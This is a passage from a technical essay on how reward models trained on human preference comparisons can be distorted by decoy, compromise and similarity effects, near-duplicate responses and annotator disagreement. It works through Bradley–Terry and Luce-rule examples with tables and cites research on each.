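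There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) warns that the way researchers ask for preferences may shape the answers. Its experiment tested whether annotators would notice that their recorded choices had been secretly swapped, but it didn't test the influence of earlier pairs.

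*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a learning system is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper and larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

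This mistake can reverse a preference. Suppose shoppers choose the cheap packet 80 percent of the time when they notice both, but half of all shoppers notice only the expensive one. The cheap packet then gets 40 percent of the sales. A Bradley–Terry model fitted as if everyone noticed both would score the cheap packet 0.41 below the expensive one instead of 1.39 above.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes with simulated robots in small grid worlds. The robots assumed a version of Luce's rule and learned from demonstrations, where a person shows what to do and the robot has to infer what else the person could have done. In most cases the mistake didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The results were worst when the person's actual set of options and the robot's assumed set each contained options the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's set.

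They also prove that mistakes about which options a person chose from cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from the true set as from the assumed one, and the reverse mistake, with the two sets swapped, must be equally likely. Pairs taken from lists don't meet the second condition, because developers leave out options that annotators saw but don't add ones they didn't see. Context effects break the first condition because they change which option the person chooses.

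The developer knows which two responses an annotator compared, but the annotator may also have had in mind the answer they hoped for. An annotator who wanted two sentences might therefore prefer the shorter of two long responses. Simonson's battery experiment suggests that even an option nobody can choose may change the odds between the others.

### How the fit itself can act like a decoy

A third response can change the score difference between two others even if no annotator sees or thinks of all three together. Suppose annotators prefer A to B half the time, and C is a poor version of A. They prefer A to C 97 percent of the time but B to C only 60 percent of the time. The data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair.

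The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's score is a sum over A's comparisons. Each comparison that A wins adds 1 minus the predicted probability of a win, and each one it loses subtracts that probability. The total is A's actual number of wins minus its predicted number. At the maximum-likelihood scores this total must be zero, and the same is true for B and C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work preceded that of Bradley and Terry.

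Write p for the predicted probability that A beats B. A's actual win rates add up to 0.50 + 0.97, or 1.47, so the predicted probability that A beats C must be 1.47 − p. B's add up to 0.50 + 0.60, or 1.10. The model gives B a probability of 1 − p against A, so the predicted probability that B beats C must be 1.10 − (1 − p), or 0.10 + p. The scores also require the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C to equal those of A over C:

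ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln((0.10 + p) / (0.90 − p)) = ln((1.47 − p) / (p − 0.47)).

The solution is p = 0.638.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 64% |
| A over C | 97% | 83% |
| B over C | 60% | 74% |

All three predictions are wrong by about 14 percentage points. The model scores A 0.57 higher than B, although annotators like the two equally. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply A's odds over B by almost 290. If the developer removed every comparison with C, the model would score A and B equally.

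C therefore raises A's score relative to B's, just as a decoy raises the target's share. C also fits Rath and colleagues' description of a good decoy, because the target almost always beats it and the competitor often doesn't. But here the effect comes from fitting one set of scores to all three pairs, without any annotator choosing inconsistently.

The example reflects a 1969 finding by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo that people are better at telling which of two shapes is larger when the shapes are similar. Annotators may easily see that C is worse than A because the two share most of their text, while B's different approach makes it harder to compare with C, even if the quality gap is the same in both cases. A Bradley–Terry model does not represent how easy a comparison is, so it treats the 97 percent result as evidence that A is better than B.

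The size of the error depends on how often annotators compare A and B directly. If they compare A and B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted probability that A beats B falls to 52 percent. If they never compare A and B, it rises to 96 percent. The second case matters because most responses in reward-model data appear in only one comparison.

Some current methods make lopsided comparisons more common. To teach the Tülu 3 models to follow instructions precisely, the researchers took a prompt with several constraints, relaxed one of them, had GPT-4o answer the easier prompt, and used that answer as the rejected response to the original prompt. *Olmo 3* reports that a large contrast between the two responses is critical for improvement, and two of the methods proposed by Melikidze and colleagues select pairs with a large expected difference in quality. Such data show clearly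 that A is better than C but reveal little about how A compares with B.

These methods still produce models that do well on standard tests. The distortion may be small in practice, or the tests may not detect it. A benchmark of school mathematics, for example, wouldn't show that a model had learned to prefer one of two equally good ways of explaining something.

### Average win rates and Arrow's condition

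The fit also determines how the model ranks responses when annotators disagree. A response's average win rate is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random. In the example, this is 73.5 percent for A, 55 percent for B and 21.5 percent for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks responses by this average if every response can have its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often. Since the Borda count ranks candidates the same way, they describe preference learning as an implicit Borda count.

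The proof uses the condition on wins, that a response's average win rate at the best fit equals the average of its predicted probabilities of beating the others. Raising a response's score, with the other scores fixed, raises all of these probabilities. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score. This can fail if responses are compared with different opponents, because a good response compared only with other good ones may win less often than a mediocre response compared only with bad ones.

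*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains language model agents to handle private information, uses a similar average directly as its reward. For each prompt, it compares several responses in pairs, on a scale from −2 to 2, and rewards each response with its average margin over the others. Suppose two responses tie, and a third loses to the first by 2 and to the second by 0.4. The first then receives a reward of 1.0 and the second 0.2, although both would receive 0 without the third.

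Bradley–Terry reward models can violate Arrow's version of independence because the Borda count violates it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. The other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Blue wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other colours. Red beats blue only 40 percent of the time but beats green every time, so its average win rate is 70 percent. With equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley–Terry model gives red a 58 percent chance of beating blue, although most of the group prefers blue.

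As in the earlier Borda count example, blue would win if the two people who like red best moved green to last place, even though nobody would change how they rank red against blue. This violates Arrow's condition and gives annotators a reason to be dishonest, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If those two people really preferred blue to green, they could make red win by claiming to prefer green to blue.

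A model based on Luce's independence condition can produce rewards that violate Arrow's because the two conditions apply to different steps. Luce's condition concerns the predictions a model makes once its scores are fixed. The predicted odds of red over blue then don't depend on whether green is available. Arrow's condition concerns how annotators' opinions determine the scores. The fit estimates all the scores together, so opinions about green can change the scores of red and blue.

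The conflict disappears when annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there are enough data. Under the model, if the odds of red over blue stay the same, any change in green's log-odds against red comes with an equal change in its log-odds against blue, so the fit changes only green's score relative to the other two. In the example, two people change how they rank green against blue but not against red. No set of scores can reproduce that, so the fit spreads the error over all three pairs.

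Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. If each pair has only one label, or if developers replace several labels with the majority label, the highest-scoring response is the one that beats every other, if one exists. Blue would win in the colour example. In the example with A, B and C, the 97 percent and 60 percent results would both count equally as wins over C, which would leave A and B tied. However, the model would no longer learn how large each majority was.

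Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, because developers usually collect only one label for each pair. But a single annotator's label may not match the majority's. In the colour example, a randomly chosen person would prefer red to blue 40 percent of the time. Across many similar prompts, a neural network would tend to average such labels, which could bring back the ranking by average win rate.

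Halpern and colleagues note one advantage of this ranking, which is that it favours responses most people find acceptable over divisive ones, though critics say it can reward blandness.

### What can pairs reveal?

Pairs can show that no set of scores fits annotators' choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) tests the product rule by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The total is zero if the rule holds. For the example above, it is 0 + 0.41 − 3.48, or −3.07. The paper proves that the further such totals are from zero, the worse the best possible scores fit.

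A test like this needs enough labels on each of the three pairs to estimate the odds, and ordinary data sets rarely have that many. Rankings can also hide inconsistency within individuals, because an annotator who ranks three responses can't report preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, even if they would have chosen that way in separate comparisons.

The reward model's features can also hide the problem. If a network can't distinguish two responses, it has to give them the same score, even if annotators treat them differently. Dong and colleagues show that more detailed features reduce this loss of information but reveal more inconsistencies that no scores can fit. In experiments with simulated data and three real data sets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit.

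Even a clear failure of the test doesn't establish its cause. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A to B by 4 to 1, B to C by 4 to 1 and A to C by 16 to 1, while the other half choose at random. Each group's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Together, the two groups prefer A to B 65 percent of the time, B to C 65 percent and A to C 72 percent. The log-odds for the first two pairs add up to 1.24, but the log-odds for A over C are 0.95. Differences between annotators can therefore produce the same kind of misfit as differences in how easy responses are to compare.

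Passing the test doesn't rule out context effects either, as the example of the red and blue buses showed. Pairs taken from lists can also hide these effects. If a third of the comparisons in the earlier example come from lists, A and B appear tied, although annotators prefer B when they see the two alone and A when they also see the decoy. To detect the effect, a developer would have to record which responses annotators saw together and show the same pair on more than one menu.

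## What happens with longer lists and near-duplicate responses?

Developers can fit Luce's rule directly to an annotator's choice from three or more responses, without splitting the list into pairs, using the same kind of loss as for pairs. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model trained this way can give the lower score to the kind of response that most annotators prefer. This can happen even when every annotator has fixed tastes and no list contains a decoy, as long as annotators disagree and lists contain several near-duplicates. The paper notes that longer lists are common when a language model drafts several replies for a support agent and learns from the one the agent picks.

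### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 60 percent of annotators want a detailed answer, 40 percent want a brief one, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. They choose from two detailed answers and one brief one. The 60 percent divide equally between the detailed answers, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. Luce's rule can match these shares exactly, but only by scoring the brief answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each detailed answer.

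If the menu had only one detailed answer and one brief one, the detailed answer would win 60 percent of the time and score higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Adding the second detailed answer lowers the first one's log-odds against the brief answer by ln 2, or 0.69, which is enough to make the brief answer score higher. The three-way choice therefore gives the wrong scores for pairs, the reverse of Debreu's record example, where scores from pairs give a wrong prediction for three options.

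Real menus vary, so Xu and colleagues assume that the starting policy generates each response independently. If both kinds of answer had equal scores, Luce's rule would predict that annotators choose detailed answers in proportion to their share of the menu. If annotators choose them less often than that, maximum likelihood gives detailed answers the lower score. Menus with only one kind of answer don't affect the difference. The majority's favourite therefore loses whenever the majority is smaller than the average share of detailed answers on mixed menus. If the starting policy writes a detailed answer with probability z and each menu has K responses, this threshold is

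F = (z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K).

The table assumes a majority of 60 percent and a starting policy that writes detailed answers 80 percent of the time. Its last column gives the best policy's share of detailed answers when the penalty weight β is 0.1.

| Responses per menu | Threshold | Detailed score minus brief score | Detailed answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.41 | 99.6% |
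| 3 | 60% | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 66% | −0.30 | 17% |

With three responses, the majority is exactly at the threshold, so the two kinds tie. In the first example, the brief answer came out ahead because every menu had two detailed answers, whereas some of these menus have two brief ones. As menus get longer, the threshold approaches 80 percent. With pairs, the threshold is always 50 percent because a mixed pair has one answer of each kind.

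A starting policy that already favours what most people want makes the failure more likely, because more of the listed answers are then similar ones that split the majority's votes. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, which also covers DPO, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy loses its influence as the data grow. When the majority is below the threshold, the trained policy eventually stops producing the majority's favourite.

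Xu and colleagues also found two methods that can fail with pairs. Inclusive learning scores a response by the logarithm of its probability under the policy. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings and 40 percent prefer one that has 100. To match their pairwise choices, the policy must make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. It then expresses the first idea only 15/115, or 13 percent, of the time. Long answers have more possible wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour length. Sequence likelihood calibration, a related method, has the same flaw. The standard pipeline avoids this flaw because its best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so extra wordings don't add probability.

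### An experiment with four responses

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give brief answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They built two training sets of 800 menus each. Each menu in the first set had one answer from each model, while each menu in the second had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30 percent of the time and to try to learn more 70 percent of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time from either kind of menu.

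The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the test set had 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, the model agreed with the annotators about 70 percent of the time. A model that always ranks one kind of answer higher can't do much better, because the annotators chose the other kind 30 percent of the time. After training on menus of four, its accuracy fell below 50 percent because it usually scored GPT-3.5's answer higher.

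The reversal follows from the 30–70 split. On a menu of four, three GPT-4 answers share 70 percent of the choices, or about 23 percent each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 percent. Under Luce's rule, the GPT-3.5 answer therefore scores higher by ln(30/23.3), or 0.25. In pairs, the GPT-4 answer scores higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. When every menu has three answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular kind scores lower if it gets less than 75 percent of the choices.

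The paper's closing illustration contains an arithmetic error. An annotator chooses a concise answer over an informative one with probability 2/5. Xu and colleagues write that, under IIA, offering three informative answers instead of one would raise this probability to 2/3. The probability would actually fall to 2/11, because the strengths are in the ratio 2 to 3 and 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3) is 2/11. The argument still holds, because an annotator who is indifferent between the informative answers still chooses the concise one 40 percent of the time, whereas IIA predicts 18 percent. The fit closes this gap by raising the concise answer's score.

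The experiment shows that a neural network can reproduce the predicted error, but not how often this happens in practice. Xu and colleagues report results for one prompt, but say that others gave similar results. They also designed the simulated annotators to form two camps and included the popular kind of response three times in every list. They describe the flaw as "not pronounced" in the most common approach, which is to fit a reward model to pairs of responses.

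The reversal also requires near-duplicates to take votes mainly from each other. A 60–40 preference is 0.41 in log-odds, so one extra near-duplicate must shift the log-odds by more than that. The shift of 0.10 that Bakshi and colleagues found in language models would leave the majority's favourite well ahead, and the 0.37 that Rajput and colleagues found would leave the two kinds almost tied.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might help, but whether it does depends on what annotators report. In the first example, if annotators rank the whole list, 60 percent put both detailed answers above the brief one, so each detailed answer beats the brief one 60–40 and the scores are correct. If they only pick a favourite, and the developer records a win for it over each rejected answer, the brief answer beats each detailed answer 40 times for every 30 losses and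 again gets an undeserved lead of ln(4/3).

### Substitution without a decoy

This failure is a similarity effect, which pooling annotators with different tastes can produce. It occurs here because annotators who want detail treat the two detailed answers as substitutes. Attraction and compromise effects play no part. Each annotator prefers the same kind of answer on every menu, and adding the second detailed answer does not raise any other answer's share, so regularity holds.

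An attraction effect would push the scores in the opposite direction, because the good detailed answer would gain votes. Removing weak responses from each list therefore guards against decoys, but may leave several good responses that split the vote.

### Near-duplicates in data made of pairs

Near-duplicates can change a reward model's scores even when annotators see only two responses at a time. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call two responses approximate clones if they are close on some measure of distance and every annotator values them about equally. Replacing an adjective with a synonym might produce such a pair. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close clone barely changes the scores of existing responses and the clone scores almost the same as the original. This definition applies only when the data match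 the population's true win rates, because otherwise extra comparisons can add real information.

Language models are likely to produce such clones because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, their responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ways of answering it. The number of versions of each answer in a data set can therefore depend as much on how developers sampled and filtered the responses as on what people prefer.

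The standard method, regularized maximum likelihood, penalizes the squares of the scores to keep them from growing without limit. It ranks responses by their average win rates, so a clone counts as an additional opponent. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three types of annotator, each following the Bradley–Terry model with these strengths.

| Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
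| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Overall, A beats B 64 percent of the time, B beats C 64 percent of the time, and C beats A 55 percent of the time. The average win rates are 54 percent for A, 50 for B and 46 for C, so A scores highest. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. B's average rises to 55 percent and A's falls to 51, so B now scores highest, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

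Without the penalty on squared scores, A's score goes from 0.12 above B's to 0.10 below it. When β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by 3.3 in the first case and divides them by 2.7 in the second.

This problem arises only when the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the choices. Here the majorities form a cycle, so every set of scores gets some pairs wrong, and the copy gives more weight to the pairs that involve C. If one set of scores fitted all the choices exactly, it would still fit them after the copy was added, and any change in the scores would come from the penalty.

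### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses. A response's weight is the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. In the example, C and its copy would split C's weight, so together they would count as one opponent and A would stay on top.

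For instance, suppose three responses sit at three corners of a square. The middle corner gets a weight of 0.25 and the other two get 0.375 each. If a fourth response is added a tenth of a side away from one of the 0.375 responses, the pair's combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original response had alone, and the other two responses have weights of 0.34 and 0.24. Of that 0.42, the new response gets 0.395 and the old one only 0.025. This uneven split hardly matters if the two have nearly the same win rates.

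Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if annotators' valuations change smoothly with distance. They also tested it on 1,000 comparisons of descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, each focused on romance, art or food. They used the same model to simulate three types of annotator whose tastes formed a circle like the one above. A second data set, also with 1,000 comparisons, added descriptions focused on restaurants, which nearly duplicated the food ones. Adding restaurants made the standard method score art highest instead of romance, while the weighted method's average scores stayed about the same.

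This confirms that the problem can still occur in a neural network that is given each response only once. But the researchers chose the annotators' preferences to produce the problem, and they write that the case study doesn't show how common or harmful clones are in practice.

The weights also depend on the choice of distance and space. Halpern and colleagues observe that instead of finding duplicates, someone using the method must specify which responses count as close. For the Paris descriptions, Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. They estimated the weights by sampling random points in a 1,500-dimensional space, although they acknowledge that many of these points may not correspond to reasonable answers. Romance still ranked first when they restricted the space to points closer to the actual responses.

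The assumption of smooth valuations can fail. A correct mathematics solution and a copy with one wrong digit may be very close in an embedding, but annotators who notice the error will value them very differently. Weighting would suppress the comparison between the two solutions, because it multiplies their weights, which are small in total. In the square, the comparison between the two close responses counts only about an eighth as much as the one between the two distant responses. But comparing the two mathematics solutions may be the best way to train the reward model to penalize the error.

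Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) weighted the Bradley–Terry loss differently, so that the scores agree with unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, and also analysed robustness to clones.

Another approach replaces single scores with a maximal lottery, which assigns each response a probability such that a response drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. In the example with A, B and C, these probabilities are about 42, 15 and 42 percent. If someone adds an exact copy of C, the two versions together still receive 42 percent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends this invariance to lotteries that protect against the worst case across several possible sets of preferences.

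Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate clones can change a maximal lottery, however close they are. If annotators prefer the new version of C to the old one 50.1 percent of the time and otherwise treat them alike, the new version takes the whole 42 percent. The two versions' total stays the same, so the change here matters only to a developer who cares which wording the policy uses.

### What longer lists can reveal about annotators

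Comparing responses only in pairs avoids the reversal that Xu and colleagues found, but it can hide how annotators differ. For example, two populations might judge a brief answer A, a detailed answer B and an equally good copy of B. In one population, half of the annotators always prefer a brief answer and half always prefer a detailed one. In the other, everyone is indifferent and chooses at random.

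| What the developer observes | Two opposed camps | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair of responses | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Choice from A, B and the copy | 50%, 25%, 25% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Same annotator makes the same choice between brief and detailed in A–B and A–copy | 100% | 50% |

Anonymous pairwise choices can't distinguish these populations, but a developer may want to treat them differently. The two camps might each deserve their own policy, whereas the indifferent annotators would accept any of the answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that such choices reveal only the overall balance of opinion. A developer can't determine from them whether to average out disagreement as noise, personalise the responses, or have the model ask the user.

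Even the average strength of preference can remain unknown. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations that both prefer one response to another two thirds of the time. In one, everyone scores the winner 0.69 higher than the loser. In the other, half the annotators strongly prefer the winner and the rest slightly prefer the loser. The average difference in this second population can be arbitrarily large without changing the win rate.

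Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting preferences among three responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their concern as the risk that binary labels mix different groups' preferences in a way that no method can undo without additional structure. Raheja and Pochhi make the stronger claim that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify annotator types.

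That is too strong when developers know who made each choice, as the last row of the table shows. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of statistical methods, anonymous data can't provide a reliable estimate of how much preferences vary between annotators. Two comparisons by the same person are enough for such an estimate. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator identify the full mix of types under mild conditions, and others in which choosing the best of three does so.

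Context effects are a reason for developers to prefer linked pairs. Methods that infer types from choices among three responses generally assume that an annotator's preferences don't depend on the menu. Suppose the population has two equal camps, but seeing two detailed answers together persuades some people who would otherwise choose the brief one. If 40 percent then choose the brief answer and 30 percent choose each detailed one, a method that allows only for two equal camps and indifferent annotators would estimate that 60 percent of the population is indifferent, even though nobody is.

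Linked pairs keep the third response out of each comparison, although an annotator may still remember it from an earlier one. They require developers to record who made each choice and to show related pairs to the same person. If developers use longer lists, they need a choice model that, unlike Luce's rule, lets near-duplicates take votes mainly from each other.

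## Are the effects mistakes or information, and what should a reward model learn from them?

A developer whose choice model can represent context effects still has to decide what to do with them. The reward model should ignore a decoy's influence if the decoy misled the annotators, but if they learned something about two responses from seeing a third, ignoring its influence would discard good evidence. Psychologists have mostly explained context effects as by-products of how people handle difficult choices. Several economists and cognitive scientists argue instead that a sensible person with incomplete knowledge would choose in much the same way.

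### Reasons, ranks and contrasts

Simonson proposed in 1989 that people who can't tell which option they value more pick the one they can best defend. An annotator torn between the brief response A and the more detailed response B would struggle to prove that detail matters more than brevity. Once the decoy is added, the annotator can point out that B is both briefer and more detailed than the decoy, which is true whatever the listener prefers. A middle option is harder to defend, because it avoids both extremes but isn't the best at anything.

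To test this, Simonson told some students that their choices would appear under their names in a booklet for the class to evaluate, and promised the others confidentiality. Expecting evaluation raised the bonus for dominating another option from 1.17 to 1.61 in log-odds. When the better beer had a decoy, it won 67 percent of the private choices and 87 percent of the public ones. When the cheaper beer had one, its share was only slightly higher in public, at 44 percent instead of 42, apparently because students expected the class to approve of quality. The compromise effect was stronger for public choices in a pilot with 147 students, but in the main study the bonus for being in the middle rose by only 0.05, which was not significant.

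*Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* finds that having to justify a choice to others maintains or strengthens the decoy effect, whereas thinking about one's own possible regret reduces or eliminates it. A developer who makes annotators defend their labels to a reviewer might therefore strengthen the effect.

People may not need an argument if they simply compare ranks. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule that averages an option's rank over the attributes, weighted by attention. When A and B are the only options, A ranks first on brevity and second on detail, and B the reverse, so both average 1.5 under equal attention. Adding the decoy leaves B's ranks unchanged but pushes A to third on detail. A's average worsens to 2, which gives an attraction effect. If the third response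 is instead the extreme one, A ranks first on brevity and third on detail, the extreme response does the reverse, and B ranks second on both. All three average 2 under equal attention, and any shift of attention favours A or the extreme response, so the rule can't produce a compromise effect.

The model in Tversky and Simonson's *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) also uses the sizes of the differences. An option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a bonus from each comparison with another option. Each bonus is the option's total advantage divided by the sum of its advantage and its disadvantage. Disadvantages count for more than advantages (loss aversion), and increasingly so as they grow. If we illustrate this by squaring each disadvantage, A and B earn equal bonuses from each other, 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25.

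| Third response | Brevity, detail | A's bonus from it | B's bonus from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy for B | 4, 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Extreme beyond B | 2, 10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Close rival of B | 4, 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

B gains more than A in the first two rows, as the attraction and compromise effects require. But B also gains more than A from a close rival that is just as good, whereas a similarity effect would make B lose ground to A. Neither this model nor the search for reasons explains why similar options take votes from each other. Comparing every option with every other has a further problem. In *Extending Compromise Models*, models with a single reference point for the whole menu performed better.

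### Values measured from the menu's average

The experiment with photographs of houses led Dumbalska and colleagues to a model of that kind. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* uses the menu's average on each attribute as the reference point. The model subtracts this average from each option's value on the attribute, passes the difference through a logistic curve, averages the results across attributes to score each option, and converts the scores into choice probabilities with Luce's formula.

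When A and B are alone, each is 1.5 points above average on one quality and 1.5 below on the other, so both have a value of 0.5. Adding the decoy lowers the average for brevity from 6.5 to 5.67 and barely changes the average for detail. A is now 2.33 points above average in brevity, and B is only 0.67 below. The logistic curve is steeper near the average, so B's value rises more, to 0.565, while A's rises to 0.535.

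To produce the compromise effect, the model must also assume that the curve is steepest below the average, so that an average response already counts as fairly good. If the steepest part is one point below the average on each quality, B's value is 0.73 and A's is 0.55 when the extreme response is on the menu. If it is exactly at the average, both stay at 0.5. Some settings also produce a weak similarity effect. The chapter reports that this model predicted held-out choices better than three other models that rescale values by the menu's average or range.

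A single factor accounted for 95 percent of the variance in people's maps of decoy influence, which suggests that one mechanism produces the different effects. But the analysis, as the chapter describes it, used raw choice shares, so part of the 95 percent may reflect people's general preference for the expensive house. The model also predicts that people with stronger compromise effects should be helped more by inferior decoys than they are put off by superior ones. The correlation was 0.57, which is better evidence for a single mechanism.

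### Preferences that build up during a choice

In 2001 the psychologists Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend published the first unified account of all three effects. In their model, a choice develops over time. At each moment the annotator attends to one quality and compares each response with the average of the others on that quality. The model adds the difference to that response's running total, and each total also lowers the totals of nearby responses on the graph.

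If attention to brevity and detail is equal, A and B each gain 0.5 points per step on average when the decoy is present, and the decoy loses 1. A response with a negative total pushes nearby responses up instead of down, so the decoy's falling total raises B's. A is too far away to benefit much. A near-copy of B has a different effect because it is not inferior. B and the copy rise together when attention is on detail, so they split those choices, while A does not have to share the choices made when attention is on brevity. In the compromise case, the middle response competes strongly with both extremes. The extremes' totals therefore tend to rise and fall together, so they split the choices made when the middle response is weak.

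Later models keep the running totals but change what goes into them. Howes, Warren and colleagues review several in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016). In Usher and McClelland's 2004 model, losses count for more than gains. A trails B by 3 points on detail and the decoy by 2, while B trails A by 3 points on brevity and never trails the decoy, so A's total grows more slowly. In Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote's 2014 model, the totals grow independently until one reaches a threshold. The annotator pays more attention to comparisons between similar values, so much of B's total comes from its advantage over the nearby decoy.

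Choices alone may not reveal which process annotators use, because these models can produce similar choice shares, but time pressure provides another test. Pettibone gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to view three options and found that the attraction and compromise effects were weaker at the shorter times. This fits a process in which comparisons accumulate, and it is evidence against decoys working only by provoking snap judgements. Giving annotators a few more seconds might strengthen the effects.

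### What a sensible annotator can learn from a decoy

Howes and colleagues argue that someone who is unsure how good the options are should take a decoy into account. Suppose the values of A, B and D are independent draws from the same distribution, and an annotator knows only that B is better than D. B is above D in three of the six equally likely rankings (B > A > D, B > D > A and A > B > D). B is also above A in two of those three, so knowing that B is better than D raises the probability that B is better than A from 1/2 to 2/3.

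If the annotator also knows that A is clearly better than D, only the rankings B, A, D and A, B, D remain, and the probability that B is better than A returns to 1/2. This gives a rational basis for Rath and colleagues' requirement that a good decoy be clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor.

The origin of the decoy matters just as much. If a developer made D by inserting a mistake into B, B was certain to be better than D, however good or bad B was. Learning that B beats D then gives no evidence about whether B is better than A. An annotator who doesn't know how D was made may still treat it as evidence and choose B, which would be a mistake. The same choice can be reasonable when the responses were sampled independently.

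Howes and colleagues also simulated a chooser who roughly estimates each gamble's expected value and separately notices which prizes and probabilities are higher. The chooser earned more money by combining the two than by using the estimate alone. Combining them also produced all three context effects. The similarity effect arose because near-identical gambles divided the choices between them. The attraction effect disappeared when the estimate had no error. After three parameters were adjusted, the simulation matched the results of Wedell's experiment on gambles to within 1.2 percentage points on average, and it reproduced the lack of an effect when the decoy favoured neither gamble.

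Phantom decoys, which people can see but not choose, fit the theory less well. It predicts that a phantom better than the target makes people choose the target less often, and an experiment with lotteries found this. Pettibone and Wedell's experiments with consumer products mostly found the opposite or no effect. In one of them, only 27 of 262 people were in the group that consistently behaved as predicted. A useful inference may therefore explain some context effects but not how most people respond to every menu.

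*Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) explains context effects by how easy options are to compare. An imperfectly informed chooser can learn quickly that B is better than a similar decoy while remaining unsure about A. The easy comparison is evidence in B's favor, so choosing B more often is reasonable. An earlier talk, *Preference reversal or limited sampling?* (Natenzon, 2016), applied this idea to túngara frogs, whose mate choices biologists had called irrational. The frogs might have stable preferences but limited information.

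The argument is also relevant to the earlier example, in which annotators liked A and B equally but a Bradley–Terry model scored A higher because A was easier to compare with a poor response C. Natenzon's model has separate terms for value and ease of comparison, and can identify stable preferences from choices that depend on the menu.

### How long should an answer be?

People can also learn what they want from a menu. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, considers consumers who are unsure how much a product would benefit them but have some idea how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone with average tastes can reasonably choose the middle of the range if the range reflects what other customers want. Kamenica (2008) makes the related argument that when a firm knows the market, it designs its product line to suit demand, so less informed customers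 can learn from the products on offer.

The same reasoning applies to an annotator who doesn't know how long an answer to an unfamiliar prompt should be. The annotator might treat the average length of the responses shown as normal and choose the response closest to it.

| Lengths on the menu, in words | Average length | Annotator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 600 | 450 | Tie |
| 100, 300, 600 | 333 | 300 |
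| 300, 600, 1,200 | 700 | 600 |

The annotator applies the same rule to the last two menus, but the preference between 300 and 600 words reverses. An annotator with a firmer opinion would be less affected. For example, someone who thinks 250 words is about right, and gives the menu's average only a fifth of the weight, would estimate from the last menu that the right length is 340 words and choose the 300-word answer.

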